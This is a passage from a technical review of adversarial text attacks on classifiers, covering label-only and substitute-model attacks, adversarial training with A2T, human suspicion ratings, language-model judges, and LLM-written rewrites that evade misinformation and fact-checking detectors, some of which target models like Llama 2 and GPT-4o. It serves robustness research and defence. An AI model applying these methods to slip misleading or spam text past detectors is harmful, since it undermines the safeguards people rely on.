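If the two groups of readers are comparable, raising the budget from 100 to 1,000 queries preserved the meaning of about one more short review in five. The extra queries made no clear difference on long reviews, although Guo and colleagues found that HQA-Attack changed many fewer words with the larger budget. Long reviews contain more clues for readers, which may explain the different results, but the readers, texts and settings also differed between the two tests.

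### Screening candidates before querying them

LBA starts from the same kind of random text but decides more carefully which candidates deserve a query. At each step it picks one of the changed words and swaps in a random synonym. It then scores the new text without consulting the victim:

$$0.25\,S+0.50\,C+0.15\,G+0.10\,P$$

$S$ is similarity to the original, $C$ is the reduction in changed words since the random start, $G$ is a check for new grammar errors and $P$ is a term for perplexity. (As printed, $P$ rises with perplexity, which must be a mistake.) LBA multiplies this score by a second one that is higher for positions where earlier changes often flipped the label. LBA is more likely to query a candidate when this product is higher relative to that of the current text. It also queries a poor candidate occasionally, which keeps the search from getting stuck.

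LBA optimises for almost exactly the measures that Guo and colleagues report, which partly explains its lead. TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack do not measure grammar or perplexity. The readers' labels are a fairer test, and on those LBA led the next best attack by only two or three points. The query counts also leave out the sentence encoder, grammar checker and GPT-2 that LBA runs on every candidate.

Choosing the weights also involves a trade-off. When Guo and colleagues gave grammar and perplexity 80% of the weight instead of 25%, perplexity on film reviews fell from 207 to 189, but the share of changed words rose from 12.4% to 15.5%.

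In one example attack on Llama 2, a large language model from 2023, LBA changes a restaurant review's praise of "top notch" service to "top buttocks". HQA-Attack's version of the same review begins "This luncheons serves altogether commodities pueblo food at appropriate prices." With 200 queries per Yelp review, the random start misled BERT on 97.1% of texts and a version of GPT-4o on 50.7%. Larger models generally need more changes, and LBA's final texts changed 8.2% of the words for BERT and 22.3% for GPT-4o.

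Attackers who see only a label can succeed more often than those who see scores. With 100 queries on film reviews, label-only attacks misled BERT on 93.6% of texts, while TextFooler, which uses scores, misled it on 51.9%. The label-only attacks start by randomly changing many words at once, but TextFooler changes them one by one and often runs out of queries. The label-only attacks also don't have to reach a minimum similarity, which makes it easier for them to succeed.

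### Starting from the original text

*PivotAttack* works forwards from the original text, which avoids the bad starting sentence. It looks for a small group of words that, if left unchanged, almost always keep the label the same, whatever happens to the other words. In the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", these words are "great" and "character". The attack then replaces them with substitutes that keep the text similar to the original, and skips versions with too many changes.

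In this kind of attack, a larger budget should produce more successes rather than better text. With 100 queries on film reviews, PivotAttack misled BERT on 47.5% of texts and changed 5.9% of the words. In the same paper, TextHoaxer succeeded on 37.0% of texts and changed 4.9% of the words. Guo and colleagues measured 93.6% and 16.9% for TextHoaxer with the same budget. The most likely reason for the difference is that the PivotAttack paper counts a text as a success only if few words changed. The higher success rate is more relevant if the attacker could use a review with about one word in six replaced, and the lower one is more relevant if not.

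PivotAttack's lead over its rivals grew as the budget rose from 50 to 500 queries in a test on Qwen2.5, a small language model that the researchers had trained on film reviews. However, two other tables give 50.6% success with 100 queries and 49.8% with 300. The second table omits the name of the victim model, so the two figures may not be comparable. The search for the decisive words contributes less than the paper suggests. When the researchers used randomly chosen words instead, success against an LSTM fell only from 50.6% to 46.0%.

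An attacker can reduce the queries per text even further by searching on a substitute model. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, collect the victim's labels for 50 texts, sort the texts and labels into a few clusters, and train a substitute to predict the cluster. The attack then does all its searching on the substitute and sends only the finished sentence to the victim. With one query per text, it succeeded on up to 50.8% of texts. The initial 50 queries add little when spread over thousands of texts, but an attacker who wants to change a single text needs 51 queries in total.

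### Generating examples for adversarial training

A model changes as it trains on adversarial examples, so examples that misled it in one pass may not mislead it in the next, and each pass needs new ones. Developers of image classifiers can generate them between small batches of training data. Yoo and Qi found this impractical for text, because the attack uses its own language models, which take up memory that the model being trained also needs.

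Their method, A2T, generates a new set of adversarial examples before each pass instead. It trains the model normally for one pass and then with adversarial examples for three more. By default it aims for a set 20% the size of the training set, and if an attack fails, it moves on to another text.

The attack itself is a simplified TextFooler. Developers can look inside their own model, so A2T ranks the words by gradient. Let $L$ be the model's error on a text and $e_i$ the vector for its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is

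$$I(x_i)=\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L\rVert_1$$

A2T measures how strongly the model's error reacts to a small change in each word's vector. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the values for all words. A2T takes substitutes from a precomputed list of each word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings.

A2T also replaces Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up to 9 GB of graphics memory, with a version of DistilBERT that needs about a tenth as much. Yoo and Qi timed the attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with BERT as the victim:

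| Attack | Seconds for 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 |
| A2T | 5,988 |

A2T is nearly three times as fast as TextFooler, mostly because of its gradient ranking. But training needs successful examples, and under its stricter rules A2T succeeds on only 42.9% of IMDB reviews, compared with 85.0% for TextFooler. If those rates also apply to the timed runs, A2T takes about 14 seconds per success and TextFooler about 20. With gradient ranking, TextFooler would take only about 10 seconds if its success rate didn't fall. A2T's advantage per successful example is therefore modest unless its examples are also better, which is the purpose of the stricter rules.

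Training remains slow even with A2T. The IMDB training set has 20,000 reviews, so a target of 20% requires 4,000 adversarial examples. At a success rate of 42.9%, collecting them takes about 9,300 attempts, or 15 hours at the measured speed. Later passes take longer because the model becomes harder to mislead. Once the success rate falls below 20%, even attacking every review in the training set doesn't produce enough examples.

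### Effects on robustness and accuracy

Yoo and Qi attacked BERT before and after this training, on 1,000 texts per dataset. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | IMDB | Film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
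| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The model learns to resist the attack used in its training. Yoo and Qi emphasise that it also resists other attacks. This is true on IMDB, where every attack's success rate fell by at least 13 points. On the other three datasets, the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE fell by at most about five points, and often by only one or two.

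The training looks much better when tested on the altered IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had misled the untrained model. The trained model classified 94.0% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the trained model afresh, generating new examples, it still succeeded 66.0% of the time.

Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed. BERT's accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and by 0.2 to 0.3 points on film reviews and Yelp, but fell by 0.1 points on SNLI. Morris and colleagues also found a slight rise in accuracy after training on strictly filtered examples, but no gain in robustness.

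### Whether a weaker search is enough

A2T uses a quick search on the assumption that this is good enough for training, because no single example matters much. In the 2020 benchmark, its ranking method matched the success rate of the usual one on Yelp. But Yoo and Qi never trained a model on examples from a slower search under the same rules, so their experiments can't show whether a better search would have produced a more robust model.

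They compared A2T with two ways of making extra training texts that don't search for the model's mistakes. One of them, training on texts machine-translated into German and back, lowered A2T's success rate on IMDB to 33.1%, against 12.7% after training with A2T. On another set of film reviews, the rates were 19.2% and 13.2%. A quick search is thus clearly better than none, at least against the attack used in training. Hauser and colleagues' random substitutions, which also involve no search, had cut TextFooler's success on Yelp by about two thirds, while training with A2T didn't reduce it. The two teams used different settings, but the contrast suggests that many varied substitutions may protect a model better than a smaller number of carefully filtered ones.

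More examples of the same kind don't seem to help beyond a certain point. Yoo and Qi varied the number from zero to the size of the whole IMDB training set, and the model was most robust with 20% of that size. Although they tried this on only one dataset, a developer can probably save more time by generating fewer examples than by speeding up the search further.

The source of substitute words clearly affects the results of adversarial training. Yoo and Qi also tested a version of A2T that keeps the same ranking and similarity model but takes its substitutes from BERT's guesses for a masked word. Training with it lowered BERT's accuracy on all four datasets, including from 85.4% to 83.8% on film reviews and from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI. When a guess reverses the meaning, the altered text enters the training data with its original label, which is now wrong. A few such examples would do little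 harm, but adversarial training adds thousands in every pass.

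## Automatic predictors of readers' judgements, used during generation

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, estimated that a person needs about a minute to judge a short film review, and used that estimate to set their raters' pay at 13 US cents per sentence. TextFooler may try 60 candidates before it misleads a classifier on one such review. If a reader had to approve every candidate, one adversarial example would take about an hour and cost about $8.

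The automatic scores that attacks use in place of readers' judgements are weak predictors of how suspicious a text looks. Tonni and colleagues compared eleven of them with readers' suspicion ratings. BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences that two texts share, had correlations of about −0.06 with the ratings. BERTScore had −0.09, and the best of the eleven, BLEURT, had −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The correlations are lower because the texts had already passed the attacks' own filters and differed little in similarity (the average BERTScore was 0.984 to 0.986 for every attack), but a search has to choose between texts of this kind.

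A better check also has to be affordable. Suppose an attack makes $q$ queries per text at $t$ seconds each and checks $m$ candidates at $c$ seconds each. If it succeeds on a share $s$ of texts and a share $v$ of its successes is valid, the time per valid example is

$$\frac{qt+mc}{s\,v}$$

A check saves time overall only if it raises $v$ enough to make up for the slower search and the lost successes.

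### Suspicion on a scale from 1 to 5

Earlier surveys asked for a yes-or-no judgement of whether a computer had altered a text. Tonni and colleagues used a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They attacked BERT by altering 603 short film reviews with each of four methods: TextFooler, BAE, the faster genetic attack, and an attack by Pruthi and colleagues (2019) that misspells words. Including the originals, this gave 3,015 sentences. Most received one rating on Mechanical Turk, and 315 received three.

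| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Faster genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Misspellings | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |

Texts from the genetic attack and TextFooler differed from the originals by slightly less than was needed for statistical significance. BAE did worst, although readers in the 2023 survey had suspected its texts less often than TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues can't explain the reversal.

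Raters gave only 27% of the altered sentences a 4 or 5, which Tonni and colleagues consider far too low to be a detection rate. Counting every rating above 1 as suspicion raises the share to 71%, which they take as agreement with the 60% in the 2023 survey. But the same rule also marks 61% of the originals as suspicious, compared with 21% in that survey. With equal numbers of original and altered texts, either rule would sort only about 55% of them correctly, compared with 69.5% in 2023, so these raters were worse at telling the two apart.

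The raters also agreed little with each other. Tonni and colleagues measure disagreement as the average distance of three ratings from their median, which can range from 0 (full agreement) to 1.33. The result was 0.61, which they describe as a little under halfway. Chance is a better comparison. Three people who picked ratings at random, in the proportions found in the whole study, would score about 0.70. All three raters agreed on 43 of the 315 sentences, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Three colleagues who are native speakers did no better, scoring 0.65 on 75 sentences.

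These figures give a rough estimate of about 0.24 for the correlation between two people's ratings of the same sentence. Even a predictor that exactly matched the average opinion of all readers would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.5 with single ratings, and about 0.7 with the median of three. BLEURT's correlation of −0.14 is poor even allowing for this limit.

### Predicting the ratings

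Tonni and colleagues trained their predictors on the sentences with one rating and tested them on the 315 with three, using the median of the three as the correct answer. The best predictor averages the outputs of two models. One is a version of BERT that takes the sentence as input. The other is a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that uses 322 numbers, of which 300 are averaged word embeddings. The rest include the share of words changed, the results of two grammar checkers, 18 values from programs that detect adversarial text, and a suspicion score from GPT-4, a large language model.

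BERT alone reached a correlation of 0.40 with the readers' ratings, the random forest 0.46, and the two together 0.515. The typical error was 1.1 points on the five-point scale. Always guessing the average rating would have given an error of about 1.3, if the test ratings varied as much as the rest.

A correlation of 0.515 is respectable when the ceiling is about 0.7. It is probably a little flattering, because this was the best of 22 models and Tonni and colleagues seem to have picked it by its results on the test sentences. A bigger problem for use in an attack is that the accuracy depends on the kind of text:

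| Test sentences | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|
| Originals | 0.50 |
| Misspellings | 0.49 |
| TextFooler | 0.37 |
| Faster genetic attack | 0.22 |
| BAE | 0.15 |

With 63 sentences per row, these figures are imprecise, but the predictor seems weakest on word substitutions, where an attack would need it most. It may partly have learned which film reviews sounded odd before they were altered. A model trained only on ratings of unaltered reviews predicted suspicion of TextFooler's sentences better (0.29) than one trained on TextFooler's sentences (0.04). For this reason, Tonni and colleagues suggest collecting more ratings of ordinary text. But a search compares different versions of one review, so knowing that the original was odd doesn't help to choose between them.

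GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake. It gave a 4 to an unaltered review that described an audience "yawning with admiration", because people don't usually yawn at what they admire. It gave a 1 to a sentence in which TextFooler had replaced "evocative" with "plaintive" and "hypnotic" with "melodious". Its scores were still among the more useful inputs, although Tonni and colleagues found that GPT-4 on its own detected altered text better than it predicted human suspicion.

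### The predictor inside TextFooler

Tonni and colleagues then added a constraint to TextFooler that rejects any candidate with a predicted suspicion above 2.5. In their sample, 61 of TextFooler's sentences had exceeded this limit, and the constrained attack found lower-scoring versions of 42 of them. (The paper reports this share as 80.3%, but 42 of 61 is 69%.) The researchers discarded versions whose predicted score was implausibly far below that of the original, which left 23 pairs.

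For each pair, five workers chose the sentence that looked more like human writing. The majority preferred the constrained version in 18 of the 23 pairs, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). In a separate test on the five-point scale, the average rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about the level of an ordinary TextFooler sentence.

TextFooler replaced "skirmishes" with "intermingled" in one sentence, which then began "the intermingled for power waged among victims and predators". The constrained attack produced "the struggles for power realized with victims and predators", which all five workers preferred. In another review, the constrained attack replaced "boring" with "tedium", producing "make chan's action sequences tedium". The predictor scored this sentence as less suspicious than the original, but three of the five workers preferred TextFooler's "uninspiring".

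This is fairly good evidence that the predictor can remove the worst sentences. The workers compared both versions side by side, and Tonni and colleagues had selected the sentences by predicted scores rather than by earlier human ratings, which might have been low or high by luck. But the sample is small, so the true share of pairs in which the constrained version wins could be from 56% to 93%. Nobody rated whether the new versions kept the meaning.

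The paper gives no running times, query counts or overall success rate, so it is unclear how much the check slows the attack or lowers its success rate. Some success is lost, because the attack failed to find a less suspicious version for 19 of the 61 sentences. The check must be slow if, as the description implies, the attack computes all 322 numbers for every candidate. Sixty candidates would then require 60 calls to GPT-4, plus calculations that trace BERT's output back to its training examples. Each call or calculation takes much longer than a query to the BERT classifier under attack.

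### Closeness to the original

In a second study, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, tried rules that need no trained predictor. They had noticed that very suspicious sentences often contain one of three faults:

- **A changed name.** A customer who imported cables "from the us and china" now gets them from "the us and porcelain".
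- **A wrong word form.** A "technical salesperson" becomes a "technician salesperson".
- **A foreign word.** "My next full years bill" becomes "my next holistic aged lois", apparently because "lois" is French for "laws".

The texts were customer reviews from the website Trustpilot, and the victim was a BERT model that predicts whether a man or a woman wrote the review. Hiding an author's gender in this way is a privacy use of adversarial text. TextFooler cut the model's accuracy from 81.9% to 8.8%. Readers saw 1,800 altered reviews next to their originals, with the changes highlighted, and rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different), with an average rating of 2.82.

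A sentence can look as if a person wrote it without resembling the one it replaced, so suspicion and closeness are separate qualities. On the film reviews from the first study, raters gave 69% of TextFooler's sentences a 1 or 2 for suspicion, but only 42% a 1 or 2 for closeness.

Of the three faults, only a changed name clearly affected the closeness ratings. The 100 reviews with a changed name averaged 3.12. The 598 with a wrong word form averaged 2.84 and the 22 with a foreign word averaged 2.78, both hardly different from the rest. Together, the three faults explain less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

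Tonni and colleagues nevertheless blocked all three. The new attack rejects a candidate if a name changes, if the new word's grammatical form doesn't fit the original word, or if a language detector doesn't recognise the new word as English. They also added other forms of the original words as possible substitutes and corrected the reviews' spelling beforehand. They ran this attack on the 449 reviews that readers had given a 4 or 5, and collected new ratings. The rating improved for 247 of the 449. For the final average they used the new version where it had improved and kept the old one otherwise, and report a fall from 2.82 to 2.54. (The counts in their own table give 2.59.)

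### How much of the improvement is chance

A sentence often gets a very bad rating only because its reader was strict, and a second reader will tend to rate it better even if nobody has changed it. This effect is large when readers disagree, and here they disagreed a lot. For the 300 reviews with three ratings, the average distance from the median was 0.62. Ratings picked at random in the overall proportions would have given about 0.56. All three readers agreed on 7% of the reviews, so pairs of readers gave the same rating at most 38% of the time.

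One can estimate how many of the 449 reviews would have received better ratings if new readers had rated the old, unchanged versions. The estimate depends on how strongly two readers' ratings of the same review correlate. It assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and treats every score as a single rating, although a sixth of the reviews had three ratings.

| Correlation between two readers | Reviews that improve by chance |
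|---|---|
| 0 | 354 |
| 0.25 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 269 |
| 0.6 | 246 |

The observed 247 is no more than chance would produce unless the correlation exceeds about 0.6. The readers disagreed with one another, which suggests that the correlation is far lower.

The fall in the average is no better evidence. Tonni and colleagues kept the old version unless the new one was rated better, so the average could not rise. Even if the ratings had been entirely random, this rule would have lowered the average from 2.82 to about 2.47, a bigger fall than the one they report.

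The three constraints can't explain all of the improvements either. At most 191 of the 449 poorly rated reviews contained any of the three faults, so at least 56 of the 247 improvements were in reviews that had none of them. Those improvements must have come from chance, the corrected spelling or the new substitutes.

Tonni and colleagues don't report how often the stricter attack failed to mislead the classifier, which could change this assessment. If it failed on 150 reviews, for example, the 247 improvements came from only 299 new sentences. That would be 83%, more than chance predicts at any correlation in the table. A fairer test would have had the same readers rate the old and new versions together, as in the first study's comparison of pairs.

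(The size of the individual improvements is also easy to misread. The paper describes 103 reviews as moving from a 4 to a 1. The totals fit only if the column headings stand for the number of points gained, which means that these reviews moved from a 4 to a 3.)

Some of the new sentences are clearly better. "China" stays "china", and "dude this place is great" becomes "mate this place is great" instead of "matti this placing is great". But the foreign-word filter missed "marchand", French for "merchant", in "a technical marchand cheerfulness mike".

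The paper does not report how much time or how many queries the checks add, or how much they reduce the attack's success rate. The checks use a name tagger, a table of word forms and a language detector. These are small, so they probably add little time per candidate. The drop in success could matter more, especially for short reviews in which few words can change.

### Five cheap criteria

Rizzo, Lo Cascio and colleagues, in *Heuristic Quality Assessment of Textual Adversarial Examples*, a paper from a 2026 conference, set out to make quality control cheap enough for hardening models, that is, for finding their weaknesses and training them to resist attacks. They score each candidate on five criteria:

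| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences of the altered text that also occur in the original |
| ROUGE | Overlap of words and word sequences between the two texts |
| GloVe similarity | Cosine similarity of the texts' word embeddings |
| BERT distance | How close a word's BERT vector lies to the average for its sentence |
| Information gain | How much a word reduces uncertainty about the output |

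For criteria that apply to single words, the program averages over the words that differ between the two texts. Each criterion $\phi_i$ gives a value from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The candidate passes if its total shortfall stays below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}(1-\phi_i)<\tau$$

With only three criteria and scores of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.81, the shortfalls are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.19, and the total is 0.42.

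Adding up the shortfalls allows a high value on one criterion to compensate for a low value on another, although Rizzo and colleagues say it prevents this. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.58 also give a total shortfall of 0.42, so a text that fails badly on one criterion passes as easily as one with three small faults. A separate minimum for each criterion would prevent such compensation.

These criteria are also doubtful choices for producing text that readers accept. BLEU and ROUGE had almost no correlation with suspicion in the study by Tonni and colleagues, and GloVe embeddings are not counter-fitted to separate antonyms.

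Rizzo and colleagues replaced the original constraints of the faster genetic attack and particle swarm with the five criteria. They attacked an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, using 100 texts per dataset. The genetic attack's average success rate rose from 64.3% to 67.1%, while particle swarm's fell from 48.3% to 43.4%.

They also report higher quality, but they measured it with the same five criteria that the attack had to satisfy, so some improvement was certain, and no one read the texts. The test with automatic detectors is more independent. A detector based on perplexity caught 32% of the new adversarial examples and 37% of those from the original attacks. Another, which looks for texts with unusual sentence embeddings, caught 40% and 47%, respectively.

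The paper describes the additional computation as minor and the alternatives as computationally demanding, but gives no running times or query counts for either. The amount of computation saved probably depends on the attack. Replacing the genetic attack's language model could save time, but the particle swarm attack has no language model to replace. Computing the BERT distance also requires running BERT on each candidate, which takes about as much computation as another query to a BERT victim.

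Rizzo and colleagues also model attacker and defender as players in a game where better examples take more resources to produce. They assume this relationship instead of measuring it, so the game is not evidence for it. They did not train any model on the resulting examples, so whether doing so would harden models against attack is untested.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can compare the meaning of two sentences without a list of faults or a formula. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, built a set of about 13,000 examples with the help of GPT-4 and trained an open model on it to score how well an altered text keeps the original meaning. They report that up to 87.9% of the examples from existing attacks were invalid, even when the attacks used a BERTScore constraint. An attack can also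 use the new score to guide its search. Because the training data was built with GPT-4, the score may reproduce GPT-4's mistakes as well as readers' opinions. Scoring each candidate also takes many times the computation of a BERT classifier, because the model has billions of parameters.

Most researchers who use such a judge apply it only to the finished texts. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the preserved meaning and fluency of texts from LBA and its rivals. Their results for film reviews can be set beside the labels from their human readers, although the two tests may have used different query budgets:

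| Attack | Correct labels from readers | Meaning, GPT-4o | Fluency, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 66.1% | 34.5% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 62.4% | 32.8% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 66.2% | 38.0% |

People and GPT-4o rank the attacks in the same order and give similar figures. But LBA leads TextHoaxer by 4.4 points with human readers and by 0.1 with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o is of little use for deciding between two similar attacks. Agreement on averages also doesn't show that GPT-4o and people would reject the same sentences, which is what matters when a judge has to accept or reject each one.

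*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tests how well two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, judge ordinary edits to individual texts. It uses 529 pairs of restaurant reviews, where the second review had been edited to change what it said about the food or the service. The models had to say whether each aspect was the same in both versions. The larger model agreed with the majority of human raters in 92% of pairs, about as often as a single human rater did. The smaller one agreed in only 77% to 84%, mostly because it reported changes that people hadn't seen.

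The researchers then used both models to filter out bad edits. The filter removed 84% of the edits that failed to make the intended change, but also half of those that people considered correct. Some of these rejections were for awkward wording or other changes in meaning, which the human labels didn't cover. The models were also inconsistent, accepting only 86% to 94% of the accepted edits when they judged them again in a different order.

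Such a filter works less well on adversarial text, because so much of it is bad to begin with. In the restaurant reviews, 83% of the edits were correct before filtering and 94% afterwards. For TextFooler's film reviews, the earlier estimate from Morris and colleagues' ratings put the valid share at about 15%, assuming a spread of 0.6 points. Suppose a judge made the same errors there, keeping half of the valid examples and 16% of the invalid ones. A thousand attempts would then give:

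| Method | Examples left | Of these, valid | Queries per valid example | Human checking per valid example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 911 | 134 | 580 | $4.10 |
| TextFooler, then the judge | 191 | 67 | 1,150 | $1.70 |
| Strict constraints of 2020 | 106 | 65 | 410 | $0.97 |

The judge leaves about as many valid examples as the strict constraints do, but it takes nearly three times as many queries per valid example. Two thirds of the examples it accepts are still invalid. Compared with TextFooler alone, it saves money only on human checking.

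If the same judge ran inside the search, it could reject a bad word early and let the attack try another, so fewer texts would be lost. But it would have to run on perhaps 60 candidates per review instead of one. The search would also be much more likely to expose the judge's errors, because an attack that tries many candidates will probably find some that mislead both the classifier and the judge.

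## Adversarial sentences written by large language models

In the attacks described so far, a search algorithm picks the words, and a language model at most suggests substitutes or evaluates the result. Since about 2024, researchers have also had large language models rewrite whole sentences, then checked whether the new versions mislead the victim model.

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion give an example in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, where their model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". A synonym attack could replace "rise" with "surge" but would leave "of", and "surge of food prices" sounds slightly wrong. A language model generates each word to fit the ones before it, so it also changed "of" to "in".

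When a large language model writes the adversarial sentences, their fluency comes from the model instead of from filters on the candidates, but nothing comparable protects the meaning. A synonym attack starts from words that are supposed to mean the same, whereas a language model can drop or add a detail and still produce a fluent sentence.

Word substitution allows a huge but finite number of altered versions, and for a very short text an attack could try them all. A large language model can reorder, merge and insert words freely, so an attack samples only a few of the possible versions, and a failure shows only that those few didn't work. Two of the usual controls also stop working. A minimum similarity between a word and its substitute means little when words aren't replaced one for one, and a limit on the share of words changed is unsuitable because even a faithful paraphrase changes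 a large share of them.

### Cost in queries and cost in computation

Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, compared three attacks by the number of queries, as most earlier papers had done. Despite the title, the five victims are BERT and four models of the same generation. The texts are short film reviews, and the ranges cover all five victims:

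| Attack | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| Misspellings | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| Replacements from a fixed list | 10–40% | 1.1–1.2 | 2.1–2.3 |

Vitorino and colleagues suggest that the third attack may be the most practical against a real system. It needs few queries largely because it has few options to try. The evidence is also limited. All the success rates are multiples of 10%, apparently after rounding, and the paper doesn't give the number of texts. It reports no similarity, perplexity, running time or human ratings, although Vitorino and colleagues noticed that BERT-Attack's sentences sometimes lost coherence, as when "ample opportunity" for action became "ample need".

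Queries are a reasonable measure of cost for these attacks, since none of them runs a model much larger than the victim. That changes when a large model writes the text. Let $c_V$ be the computation for one query and $c_W$ the computation for each token (a word or part of a word) that the writer reads or writes. If the attack makes $q$ queries and the writer handles $k$ tokens per text, a valid example costs

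$$\frac{q\,c_V+k\,c_W}{s\,v}$$

where $s$ is again the success rate and $v$ the valid share. A query count leaves out the second term.

The experiments by Przybyła and colleagues show how large that term can be. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. BERT has 110 million parameters, and OLMo, the model that generates their rewrites, has 7 billion. Their fact-checking texts average 41 words, or about 55 tokens, so one query to BERT takes about 12 billion operations. In each round, OLMo processes perhaps 135 tokens of instructions and text and generates five versions of the text, about 275 tokens. This takes about 5,700 billion operations, roughly the same as 470 queries to BERT.

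On these texts, BERT-Attack used 46.6 queries on average and rewriting used 33.6, but rewriting takes about eleven times as much computation, even if one round of writing is enough. Against a victim model with 7 billion parameters, a round of writing takes only as much computation as seven or eight queries, so the two attacks need about the same amount in total. Query counts still matter to an outside attacker.

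Query counts can also leave out preparation. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) counts queries to the target during an attack but not those used to train the attacking model, on the grounds that training uses cheap offline models.

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports the money and computing time its attacks required. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were each used both to write the adversarial texts and as the target, with up to eight rounds of feedback. A simple version of the attack cost $0.015 per text on GPT-4o, and a version with more model calls per round cost $0.070. On toxic comments, both versions misled GPT-4o 75% of the time, so each success cost about $0.02 with the simple version and $0.09 with the other, if the average prices apply to that dataset. On spam text messages, the extra calls raised the success rate from 25% to 52%, but each success still cost more than twice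 as much. With Llama 3, the simple version took 1.5 minutes of graphics-card time per text and the other took 7 minutes.

### Three studies and what they measured

Three studies give a fuller picture of rewriting. Besides the one by Przybyła and colleagues, they are Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, and Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. None of them measured everything that the earlier sections used to judge quality and cost:

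| | Przybyła and colleagues | Bethany and colleagues | Pfründer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | BERT, an LSTM and two Gemma models, trained to spot misinformation | Four fact-checking systems | ModernBERT, trained to spot invented stories |
| Comparison | Word substitution | Word substitution and misspelling | People, plain paraphrases |
| Query limit | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Time or money | Not reported | Both | Time, for people only |
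| Similarity | BLEURT | BERTScore and others | Not reported |
| Perplexity | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Human ratings | Meaning and naturalness | Only to set thresholds | Fit with a summary |

### Whole rewrites and small edits

Przybyła and colleagues tested two ways of using a writer model. One sends whole rewrites to the victim. The other splits each rewrite into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and runs a beam search over combinations of them. The table gives success, similarity and queries against BERT:

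| Texts, average length | BERT-Attack | Small edits | Whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, 24 words | 34.6%, 0.72, 40 | 38.7%, 0.71, 28 | 56.3%, 0.54, 26 |
| Fact-checking, 41 words | 30.9%, 0.76, 47 | 44.4%, 0.82, 34 | 64.4%, 0.73, 25 |
| Rumours, 320 words | 5.3%, 0.53, 49 | 14.2%, 0.87, 45 | 17.1%, 0.69, 45 |
| Partisan news, 709 words | 0%, –, 50 | 18.5%, 0.94, 44 | 30.0%, 0.90, 38 |

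On all four kinds of text, whole rewrites succeed more often than small edits but are less similar to the original. The similarity averages include only successful attacks, so the two averages cover different texts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.71 for small edits versus 0.54 for rewrites.

BERT-Attack fails on news articles mostly because of the query limit. It needs one query per word to rank the words, so it uses up its 50 queries before changing anything in a 709-word article. A variant that skips the ranking and visits words in random order succeeded on 11.0% of the articles. When Przybyła and colleagues raised the limit to 250 queries, a word-substitution attack with a beam search overtook both kinds of rewriting on a score that combines success and similarity.

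Two linguists compared rewritten texts with the output of the best substitution attack, without knowing which was which. These are the shares of clear choices that went to the rewritten text, from a sample of 350 pairs:

| | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Partisan news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better at keeping the meaning | 64% | 66% | 69% | 75% |
| More natural | 53% | 40% | 52% | 59% |

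Rewriting was clearly better at keeping the meaning but hardly more natural, the opposite of what one would expect from a fluent language model. Some of this result is due to noise in the judgments. When both linguists chose a side on naturalness, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The examples suggest another reason. The claim that a film is "an american 1986 film" became "an american 1986 american movie". The splitting seems a likelier cause than the language model's tendency to make things up, which Przybyła and colleagues blame. OLMo may well have written "a 1986 American movie" and the search used only the end of the phrase. The paper doesn't specify which version the linguists saw, but its examples look like small edits. BERT-Attack changed the same claim to "an american 1987 film", which reads naturally but is false.

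### Rewriting claims for fact-checking systems

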